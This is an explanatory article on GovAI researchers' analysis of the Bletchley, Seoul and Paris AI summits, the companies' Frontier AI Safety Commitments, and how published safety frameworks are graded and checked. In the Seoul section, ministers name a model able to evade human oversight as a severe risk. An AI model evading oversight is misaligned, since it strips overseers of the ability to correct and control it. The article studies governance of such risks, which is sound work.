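# GovAI on the Seoul and Paris AI summits, 2024 to 2025

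## GovAI, the AI summits and what companies promised in Seoul

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. In 2024 and 2025, several of its researchers and their co-authors wrote about a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Shortly before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the credibility of the series depended on participants keeping such promises.

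### The organisation and its researchers

GovAI grew out of the University of Oxford and dates its work to 2016. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that its mission is to help institutions "make better AI governance decisions", through research and by training people for the field. During 2024 the full-time staff grew from about 20 to 30, and the organisation spent about $6 million. It also separated from Effective Ventures, the fiscal sponsor that had run its operations, and became fully independent, with legal entities in the United States and Britain. Its large donors included Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several anonymous individuals.

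Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, the director of policy and research, both hold senior posts at GovAI and wrote on the summits. Jonas Schuett leads the risk management team, which works on the policies that companies promised in Seoul. Claire Dennis and Ben Clifford wrote on the Paris summit with Garfinkel, Anderljung and Robert Trager. A separate briefing by Lucia Velasco, Martinet and colleagues lists Trager and Velasco, who wrote for GovAI on what the summit series should focus on, as researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. GovAI attaches a notice to its blog posts that they represent their authors' views and not the organisation's, so the overlapping arguments about the summits are those of named people and not, strictly speaking, a GovAI position.

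GovAI attended the Seoul summit, gave some of the companies feedback on their draft policies, and in November 2024 co-hosted a conference on the Seoul promises with the British government's AI testing body. About 100 people from companies, universities and civil society came, and the programme had 51 papers. This involvement gave GovAI's researchers a close view of how companies were going about the work, but it also meant that they were later judging work they had helped with.

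### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government brought about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of control. China and the United States both signed, and Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, call it the first major international declaration on AI safety to have both countries' signatures. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced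 AI models and study their risks. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The countries present also backed a scientific review of the risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The review became the International AI Safety Report, and an interim version was published in time for the Seoul summit.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted a smaller follow-up to the Bletchley summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Heads of government met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. The summit gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety, which had been Bletchley's main theme. Under innovation, ministers discussed access to AI resources for small firms and universities, retraining for workers, and low-power chips. Under inclusivity, they discussed sharing the benefits of AI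 and helping developing countries build expertise. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco treats this as the first step in a widening of scope that went much further in Paris.

Governments agreed on three documents, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They annexed a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science and to build an international network for it. The next day, 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer, more specific ministerial statement. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They planned to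 work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

China signed none of the three. Its absence from the Seoul Declaration is weak evidence that its position had changed since Bletchley, although Dennis and colleagues count it as a loss. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an overview by the Washington think tank CSIS, the organisers invited China only to the ministerial meeting, as they had at Bletchley, so China seems to have had no seat at the session that adopted the declaration. Its absence from the ministerial statement is better evidence, because Chinese officials came to Seoul in person and joined the discussions, as the UK government reported in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

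### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies made their promises in a short, separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It has a preamble, three "outcomes" and eight numbered commitments, with a few definitions at the end. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the original version, has the full text.

| Outcome | No. | What each company undertakes to do |
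|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and monitor how close a model comes to them |
| | III | Explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold |
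| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above |
| Accountability | VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources, and keep its internal governance under review |
| Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it is implementing the commitments, with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive information |
| | VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

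In the preamble, each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, showing how it had met the commitments. A safety framework is a company's published policy for keeping severe risks from its frontier AI at an acceptable level. This promise is the easiest in the document to check because it has a deadline.

The most important part of the commitments is the risk threshold, the level at which a risk counts as intolerable unless the company reduces it. A company could state a threshold directly, for instance as the largest acceptable increase in the chance that criminals use its model to cause a given amount of damage. Such probabilities are hard to estimate, so a company may prefer to name a capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and treat any model that has it as too dangerous without extra safeguards. The commitments allow either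 approach or a mixture. Under them, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Industry uses the term "threshold" much more loosely than the Seoul text, where it marks a risk that nobody should accept as it stands. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as points at which a model's potential risks "warrant deeper inspection" and in some cases stronger safeguards.

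The strongest promise applies when a model's risks reach a threshold. The company then applies safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and continues developing or deploying the model only if it judges that this remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", where no safeguards would achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper, a company could therefore have to abandon a model before releasing it.

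### What the text leaves to the companies

The company controls every step in that sequence, from setting the threshold and testing the model to deciding whether the safeguards work and estimating the remaining risk. A company that sets a high threshold, or is very confident in its own safeguards, may never have to stop. Governments have only a limited role. Companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The preamble also allows a company's approach to "evolve", provided that it tells the public and gives reasons. The wording would not prevent a company that did both from raising a threshold its next model was about to cross.

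The Seoul commitments also do not specify how much evidence a company needs before it declares a model safe enough. One way to fill this gap could be to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, but the commitments require nothing like this. Other safety-critical industries already rely on safety cases, and GovAI researchers have worked with Britain's institute on versions for AI. In one, a developer argues that its model is safe to deploy because its hacking skills are too weak to add much to the risk.

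The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no regulator, no penalty and no body to judge whether a framework is good enough. Commitment VIII comes closest to external scrutiny, meaning review by independent parties of whether a framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. Under it, companies explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders, so a company could comply by explaining that it involves none. Companies also promise public transparency, but they may withhold information where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself whether these exceptions apply, though it should still share the fuller version with trusted actors such as its home government.

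Supporters acknowledged this weakness. In the UK government's press release on the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the signatory xAI, called the commitments a foundation for domestic regulation. Garfinkel called them "a crucial and historic step forward". He expected them to speed up progress towards shared standards, help the public judge whether individual companies do enough for safety, and lead to better-informed policy. These effects don't require enforcement, but the public can judge companies only if the companies publish frameworks specific enough to compare.

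### Who signed

Sixteen companies signed the commitments on 21 May 2024. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine from the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu AI). Zhipu signed although the Chinese government had signed nothing in Seoul.

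On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government added more organisations, according to the update note on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the number of later signatories as four, bringing the total to twenty. Comparing the original sixteen with the companies listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that the four were Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

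### Did companies agree to let governments test models before release?

Dennis and colleagues write that companies agreed in Seoul to grant access for safety testing before deployment. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the signing, places that agreement at Bletchley Park six months earlier.

The official papers point to Bletchley, but the statement on testing issued there contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. On the summit's second day, ten governments, the European Union and a group of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the statement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not present that day and did not join, Rappler reported. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and agreed that evaluations should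 happen both before and after deployment.

British officials described the outcome in firmer terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before their release. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) goes furthest, reporting that companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models and that Britain "welcomed commitments" from them to work with its institute on testing before deployment. So companies made commitments of some kind at Bletchley, but the evidence for them comes from the host's account, not the text the companies endorsed.

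The Seoul documents contain no equivalent and do not oblige companies to give governments access to unreleased models, so Dennis and colleagues appear to have named the wrong summit. In Seoul, companies promised to assess risks themselves before deployment and to consider, "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments. They also affirmed as good practice external red-teaming, in which outside testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Ministers recognised a growing role for governments in promoting credible external evaluations.

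The first complaints came a month before Seoul. Computer Weekly cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had not yet given Britain's institute access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, a spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

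## What GovAI's researchers wanted from the summits, and the case for a wider agenda

GovAI's researchers set out their hopes for the summit series in three blog posts, from March 2024, November 2024 and January 2025. In all three, they favour a series centred on frontier AI and its safety, though for somewhat different reasons. The French government, which hosted the third summit, thought such a narrow conversation left out most of the world.

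### How effort at one summit affects the next

Eleven weeks before the Seoul summit, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues warned in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* that international forums often become less productive over time. Governments look partly to each other when deciding whether to send their most senior people, how hard to negotiate beforehand, and whether to sign anything bold. If some governments send junior officials, others have less reason to send ministers, and each one that follows suit weakens the case for the rest. Ambition can reinforce itself in the same way.

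The paper gives no example of a forum with either outcome, so this is a plausible but untested account of how governments behave. If it is right, an early summit matters beyond its immediate results because it shapes what everyone expects of the next one.

GovAI's researchers argued that participants drift away from a forum when they no longer see its purpose or no longer believe it can succeed. They wanted the Seoul organisers to address both problems. The organisers could make the purpose clear by presenting early findings from the scientific review of AI risks and holding discussions on "preparedness gaps", such as weak auditing or missing safety standards. They could show that progress was possible by inviting governments, companies and research institutes to report what they had done since Bletchley. A long-term plan for the series would give participants a reason to keep coming.

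The most specific proposal was for companies to commit to updating their safety policies, sharing new versions at each summit and adhering to them. Seven companies had published reports on their safety practices for Bletchley. The authors thought it "particularly promising" for companies to commit to thresholds based on a model's capabilities. The Seoul summit produced much, but not all, of what they asked for.

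| Proposal in March 2024 | Result in Seoul in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Present early findings of the scientific review | The interim report came out in time for the summit |
| Have governments report on their safety initiatives | Japan, South Korea and Canada announced AI safety institutes, according to CSIS |
| Persuade companies to adopt threshold-based safety policies | Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks with risk thresholds |
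| Have companies bring updated policies to every summit, perhaps with yearly comments from independent experts | Companies had one deadline, the Paris summit, and no independent body to judge their frameworks |
| Set out the goals of the series in more detail | Ministers planned work on when risks become severe, but the summit also added innovation and inclusivity as themes |
| Start a working group on whether the world needs new AI institutions | Ten countries and the European Union stated their intent to build a network for safety science |

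The post did not necessarily cause the close match on company policies. Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies of this kind, which the post cites as models. Similar ideas had also come up at a GovAI workshop in 2023. Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reports a suggestion from the workshop that companies commit to pausing development if tests produced certain results.

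The single deadline differed significantly from the proposal, which would have had companies bring a new version of their policies to every summit. Other participants would then have noticed when a company let its policy lapse. With only one date fixed in advance, any later check would depend on whether future hosts chose to ask for an update.

### Velasco's answer to a crowded calendar

By November 2024, France had planned a much broader programme for Paris. Velasco asked what the summit series could offer that other forums did not. Leaders were already expected at the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several United Nations and OECD meetings on AI, and they could not attend everything. If the summits covered the same topics as those meetings, the most senior people would go elsewhere.

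Velasco proposed a forum that gives companies and civil society a real role, deals mainly with "advanced AI" (defined much like frontier AI), and works closely with the AI safety institutes. Companies should be included, Velasco argued, because they made promises in Seoul that Velasco thinks "simply could not have occurred" at a meeting of states such as the G7. Velasco suggested that different kinds of participants have equal representation on planning committees, with governments keeping the final decision. The focus on advanced AI would fill a gap, since no other major forum had made it the main subject. The institutes could supply expertise and use the summits to agree on shared research, common tests and perhaps a joint response to new risks.

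This gives the series a limited role alongside other bodies. Velasco wanted it to complement the UN's Global Digital Compact, a framework that 193 countries had adopted, and to invite people from other initiatives to avoid duplicating their work. A three-to-five-year plan, with working groups that continue between summits, would keep each host from having to start over.

Garfinkel and colleagues worried about losing momentum, and the January 2025 post is largely about keeping the United States and China involved. Velasco worried instead about the limited time of senior people and the limited resources of hosts, and made no particular case about the two countries. Velasco also gave more room to civil society and covered the opportunities of advanced AI as well as its risks.

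Tying the series to the safety institutes has a drawback, however, because China did not belong to their network. Velasco acknowledged this two months later as lead author of *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a briefing written with 29 others. They warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China and other non-members might feel excluded and lose interest.

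### Three tests for Paris

Dennis and colleagues published their post on 22 January 2025, less than three weeks before the Paris summit. They proposed to judge the summit by whether it secured the future of the series, drew senior engagement from both the United States and China, and brought progress on the promises made at Bletchley and in Seoul.

Their first test required agreement on what future summits would cover, who would host them and when. They favoured advanced AI trust and safety as the subject because no other international forum dealt exclusively with it. They thought a summit every six to nine months, about as often as the series had managed so far, might suit such a fast-changing technology. But heads of government are hard to gather that often, so participants would probably need to choose hosts two summits ahead.

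Dennis and colleagues thought it might be important for the host country to be home to frontier AI companies, but this would unfairly rule out most countries. They suggested that a leading AI state and another country co-host each summit.

Four of the five authors also co-wrote the briefing by Velasco and colleagues, which makes different recommendations on both points. It proposes one main summit a year, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between. Leading AI countries would bid to host, with the region rotating where feasible. The briefing lists joint hosting as an option but warns of deadlock if the hosts disagree. It also states that its authors did not all agree with every recommendation, so neither version should be taken as a settled plan.

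On the second test, Dennis and colleagues warned that without the United States and China, the series might become a "largely empty exercise". Most leading AI companies are American, and the incoming Trump administration was talking more about national security than about safety or social impact. The authors therefore wanted security to be a core agenda item alongside safety, and thought this would probably be vital to keeping American leadership in the series.

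On China, they argued that the summits were the only international AI forum outside the UN in which China saw itself as a founding member. They also argued that China did not regard the G7 or the OECD as legitimate venues for global rules, and that the UN was badly suited to detailed technical deals between major powers. Before Bletchley, Garfinkel and Heim had reported a related argument that China would be more willing to adopt rules it had helped to write. One participant in their workshop had disagreed, expecting China's presence to make the talks less productive. In 2025, Dennis and colleagues hoped that China would send senior ministers to Paris and encourage companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance to sign the Seoul commitments.

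The third test was modest. They wrote that locking in earlier promises might matter more than strengthening them, because demanding too much too soon could drive participants away, especially during a change of US president. This fits the reasoning of the March 2024 post, though it sounds less ambitious. A bold proposal that major powers publicly refused would show everyone else that they could refuse too.

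Dennis and colleagues wanted updates on the company frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes. They also hoped for more company signatories, a renewed mandate for the report and new joint research by the institutes. Their tests make the desired direction clear but are less clear about what would count as a pass. For example, they ask for both senior attendance and renewed commitments from the two powers, without explaining how to score a country that provides only one.

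### The French case for a wider agenda

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that "safety" tends to focus on risks and so to "prevent people from being on the front foot". France called its meeting the AI Action Summit instead. Bouverot wanted it to be "not only a conversation for the happy few", and to show people in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia that they could take part in AI, for which they would need computing power, data and practical training. She doubted that a summit about frontier models and red-teaming would mean much to ordinary citizens, and wanted to discuss what AI could do for cancer detection, education and the climate.

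According to the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, only seven countries, including France, took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. Bouverot writes there that people consulted around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and asked for a say in its design and governance. France made India co-chair and invited almost 100 countries.

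The programme had five tracks. The public interest AI track was meant to produce a global platform for shared data and open models, so that countries would depend less on a few private companies. The future of work track covered training, working conditions and ways to measure AI's effects on jobs. The innovation and culture track covered wider use of AI, copyright, reliable news and support for more languages. The global governance track was meant to coordinate the many existing initiatives and open them to more countries. Safety was part of the trust in AI track, which also covered disinformation and discrimination.

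Many of these problems already affected people, and the organisers treated them as needing government action now. They called AI's energy use unsustainable, citing a forecast that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three main objectives for the meeting: wider access to independent, safe and reliable AI, less environmental damage, and effective and inclusive governance. But none of them specifically concerns severe risks from frontier models.

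Some French officials also distrusted the safety agenda. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, describes a report by the government's AI commission, which Bouverot had co-chaired. The report largely dismissed severe frontier risks as hype, and suggested that others were using them to justify barriers that would protect the dominant American companies. Pouget thought a message of openness would appeal to the many countries most worried about missing out on AI, but that France still had to convince them it was not simply protecting its own companies, such as Mistral AI. Pouget also thought France needed a better answer on severe risks than denial, since both the public and experts called for caution. Several pages of the press kit promote French start-ups, research and nuclear electricity for data centres, which does little to settle the doubt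 about France's motives.

The two sides were closer on company promises than the summit's change of name suggests. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that she wanted the summit to take stock of existing voluntary commitments and not add new ones. Dennis and colleagues also put existing promises first. Bouverot went further by arguing that standards should replace voluntary promises, with companies publishing how they measured up. She opposed new pledges partly because pledges seemed too weak, a criticism that someone worried about severe risks could share.

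### Does breadth bring people in or push safety work out?

The GovAI researchers accepted part of the French case for a wider agenda. Dennis and colleagues thought it could raise awareness and bring in emerging AI powers such as India. They called the new discussions of shared benefits and public uses of AI "critical". Velasco agreed that some subjects would get attention they lacked elsewhere, and that people might better understand how different problems were connected. GovAI had already published a post in October 2023 urging developed countries not to underestimate the value of including the Global South.

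Dennis and colleagues warned that a broad programme could weaken the original focus on safety and the habit of securing concrete promises. Velasco explained in more detail that ministers and executives cannot engage deeply with five subjects in two days, so they will treat all of them thinly or neglect some. Velasco also expected that hosts with less money would struggle to continue everything the previous host began, and that declarations would pile up until nobody could keep track of them. In *From Safety To Action*, Neuillé (2025) was more sympathetic to France's opening to countries beyond the United States and China, but also thought that France's strategy risked diluting earlier progress.

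The disagreement is about whether a wider agenda brings in participants that safety work needs or displaces that work. It could do both, so it matters who joins and what they then do. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* credits the wider agenda with a week of side events involving thousands of people and hundreds of organisations. This is strong evidence that a wider agenda attracts people, but it shows little about whether they helped to test models or hold companies to their promises.

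The earlier summits don't settle whether a wider agenda helps or harms. The United States and China both came to Bletchley when safety was the main subject, so neither needed a broader programme to attend then. Seoul added two themes and still produced the most detailed company promises of the series, which is evidence against the idea that any widening is harmful. CSIS nevertheless thought that the complaint about dilution in Seoul "has some merit". Seoul was also a small meeting, so its success is weak evidence about a summit with five tracks and almost 100 invited countries.

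Dennis and colleagues themselves relied on the argument for a wider agenda when they proposed adding security to keep the United States involved. France would have found this hard to welcome because, as Pouget explains, it saw the American and British emphasis on security as a threat to open competition. The disagreement was therefore partly about which participants were worth changing the agenda for. Dennis and colleagues gave priority to the two countries with the most advanced AI, while the French organisers gave priority to those with little say over it.

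Velasco and colleagues tried to satisfy both with two tracks. A core group of perhaps 15 countries and the European Union, including China and India, would work on the governance of advanced AI with the leading companies. A second, wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest, with the host setting the agenda. Political declarations would concentrate on the first track to keep other subjects from crowding it out.

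This would protect safety work but only partly answer the French complaint. Countries outside the core group could not host a summit, vote on who hosts, or sit on the steering committee. They would gain a place to discuss AI's benefits while others negotiated the rules for the most powerful systems. The briefing acknowledges the risk of seeming exclusive and suggests publishing membership criteria and reviewing them periodically. Many of the 119 absent countries would struggle to meet those criteria, which include national AI capabilities and having leading developers within a country's jurisdiction.

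The worry about dilution continued after Paris. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and Chatham House predicted that the meeting would probably not produce a meaningful agreement on governance because it was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". Five months later, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update to the earlier briefing, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) again called for two tracks, so that wider public engagement would not displace sustained work on frontier AI.

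## Whether published safety frameworks can hold companies to account

The public can judge companies by their frameworks, as Garfinkel hoped, only if outsiders can tell a good framework from a bad one and check whether the company is following it.

### Who published

In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. Ten of them were among the sixteen companies that signed the commitments in Seoul. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later, though Magic published its framework in July 2024, before signing. xAI had only a draft. It released the final version in August 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI.

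Eight of the twenty signatories were missing from METR's list of companies with published safety frameworks. According to METR, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI on its devices. These two cases explain why Stelling and colleagues name six companies that broke the promise, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight.

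A year later, in March 2026, the total was still twelve companies, including Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. So two in five signatories had not kept the promise that was easiest to check.

### A rubric for grading frameworks

In September 2024, when only four companies had safety frameworks, GovAI researchers Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a way for outsiders to grade the frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets out seven criteria in three categories, with two to four indicators per criterion and 21 in all. Graders mark a framework from A to F on each criterion. An A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion and that the effort clearly matches the stakes. A D means that it partly satisfies the criterion but has major weaknesses, and an F means that it fails completely.

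Suppose a company publishes precise capability thresholds, explains why it chose each one and names the tests it will run, but commissions no audit and asks no outside expert to review its plans. The grades below are illustrative.

| Category | Criterion | What graders ask | Illustrative grade and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | C: the reasoning is clear, but little evidence supports it |
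| | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | D: the company updates it, but includes no safety margins |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the promises to keep? | B: the tests exist and the company has people to run them |
| | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | C: a named executive is responsible, but nobody separate monitors the work |
| | Empowerment | Do the staff involved have enough resources and autonomy? | D: nothing protects them from pressure by product teams |
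| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the promises and the reasons for them? | A: thresholds, tests and reasons are all public |
| | External scrutiny | Do third parties review the framework and its use? | F: nobody does |

These grades average about a C, but reporting only the average would hide the main problem, which is that outsiders know exactly what the company has promised but cannot find out whether it is doing it. For this reason, Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They point out that a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would deserve no praise, even with an A for everything else.

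"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to apply its rubric. The cheapest is a survey of independent experts, ideally more than twenty, whose grades the organisers average. In a Delphi study, experts fill in the survey, read a summary of each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them at a workshop and then revise their grades. This takes longer, and experts may defer to the most prominent person in the group instead of the best argument. In an audit, graders can read confidential documents and interview staff, but this is expensive and depends on the company's cooperation. Only an audit would help much in grading criteria such as empowerment, because a published policy reveals little about whether a safety team can stand up to the people selling the product.

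Alaga and colleagues admit several other limits. A company can learn from the criteria what to improve but not how. The criteria are hard to measure objectively and probably incomplete, and applying them takes expertise that few people have. Graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. Alaga and colleagues tried the rubric only on hypothetical frameworks, so they had no evidence that different experts would agree about a real one.

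### How much risk, and how much evidence?

The Seoul text asks companies to say which risks they would find intolerable, but it does not say how much risk is too much or who has the right to decide. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), propose that companies start with a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, as other industries do. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI company would then trace how a model could cause the harm and find the capability at which the risk would pass the limit. It would use that capability as the threshold in its tests, because the risk itself is so hard to estimate. Fixing the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable, though it also gives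 the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set these limits.

The commitments leave open what evidence companies should provide. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues recommend safety cases. A safety case covers one model in one setting, whereas a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. The developer starts by presuming that the model is unsafe and must argue that it is safe. It must show that it followed its framework and also justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model below the framework's thresholds could not cause unacceptable harm. Someone else then reviews the argument. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, and that critics think safety cases create false confidence.

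Companies have adopted safety cases to some extent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks commonly call for a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), however, finds that work on safety cases for AI alignment rarely treats them as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life.

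### The San Francisco conference and GovAI's advice to companies

GovAI and Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) held their invitation-only conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. The call for papers, in AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), covered weak points in the commitments: who should set thresholds and why, whether thresholds should depend only on capabilities, and how anyone could check that they were adequate. It also covered how tests might miss risks, how to protect models from theft, and which information companies should give to the public and which only to governments. Companies could also bring draft frameworks for comment.

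The organisers intended to publish most of the papers. GovAI later reported "several areas of consensus" but did not name them, which makes it hard to hold any company to what the participants agreed. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, February 2025) summarised current thinking from companies, governments and researchers on how to write a framework. The paper is useful guidance, but it does not record what the conference agreed.

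Giving companies feedback, as GovAI did, has advantages over grading their published frameworks. An adviser who sees a draft can argue for a stricter threshold before publication and learn which demands the company finds impractical. But advisers may be lenient toward a framework they helped improve, or toward a company whose next draft they hope to see. GovAI's annual report does not name the companies that received feedback, so readers cannot allow for this possible bias when GovAI's researchers assess one of them.

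GovAI has had closer ties to Google DeepMind, where its founder, Allan Dafoe, worked while chairing GovAI's advisory board. He left the board in 2024. Under its conflict-of-interest policy from his time as chair, GovAI asked people with moderate or strong conflicts to stay out of the decisions concerned. None of this shows that anyone softened a judgment. SaferAI also had ties to a company it assessed. It helped G42 write its framework and then ranked it third of twelve, and its study discloses the connection. Few people know this subject well, and many of them have worked with the companies or with each other. Malcolm Murray, for example, is one of the study's lead authors and also a GovAI affiliate.

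### What graders found in the frameworks

Sceptics doubt that a framework can restrain a company that words its promises vaguely, sets its own thresholds and faces no penalty for missing them. The SaferAI study is the most detailed check on the wording. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more reviewed it, and the study gives the reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

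They chose narrow criteria because they think broad ones, such as "robustness" in the GovAI rubric, name important qualities but don't specify which practices would satisfy them. Alaga and colleagues had conceded much the same. With narrow criteria, a company can see which sentence is missing from its framework.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Amazon and Microsoft with 18% each, Nvidia and xAI with 16% each, Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%. These scores look very low partly because the authors deliberately set a standard well beyond current practice in a young industry. It is fairer to compare companies with what their competitors already do. A company that copied the best provisions across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

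The details support the complaint about vagueness. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say. Thresholds are little clearer, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which Koessler and colleagues had wanted companies to do first. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework mainly concerns harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, not catastrophes.

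xAI shows what a company can do with thresholds it sets itself. Its draft framework contained specific ones. Its Grok 4 model then exceeded those for cyber capabilities, and the final framework left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework promised to share them.

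The study assesses only whether a company has made a promise, not whether the promise is well designed or whether the company keeps it. A careful company that publishes little could therefore score below a careless one that writes well. Rankings also depend on what graders count. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind ahead. The index uses 33 indicators and covers companies' wider safety practices as well as their frameworks.

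### Checking whether companies comply

In May 2025, Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its own framework, which the published text alone cannot show. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews. The authors argue that staff tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that a reviewer may hear about problems employees have kept from their managers. Rivals would also get evidence that a competitor was following its framework, which could ease the pressure to rush.

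Reviews also bring costs and security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest tracking which files reviewers open and limiting each reviewer's access, because AI companies have unusually valuable secrets.

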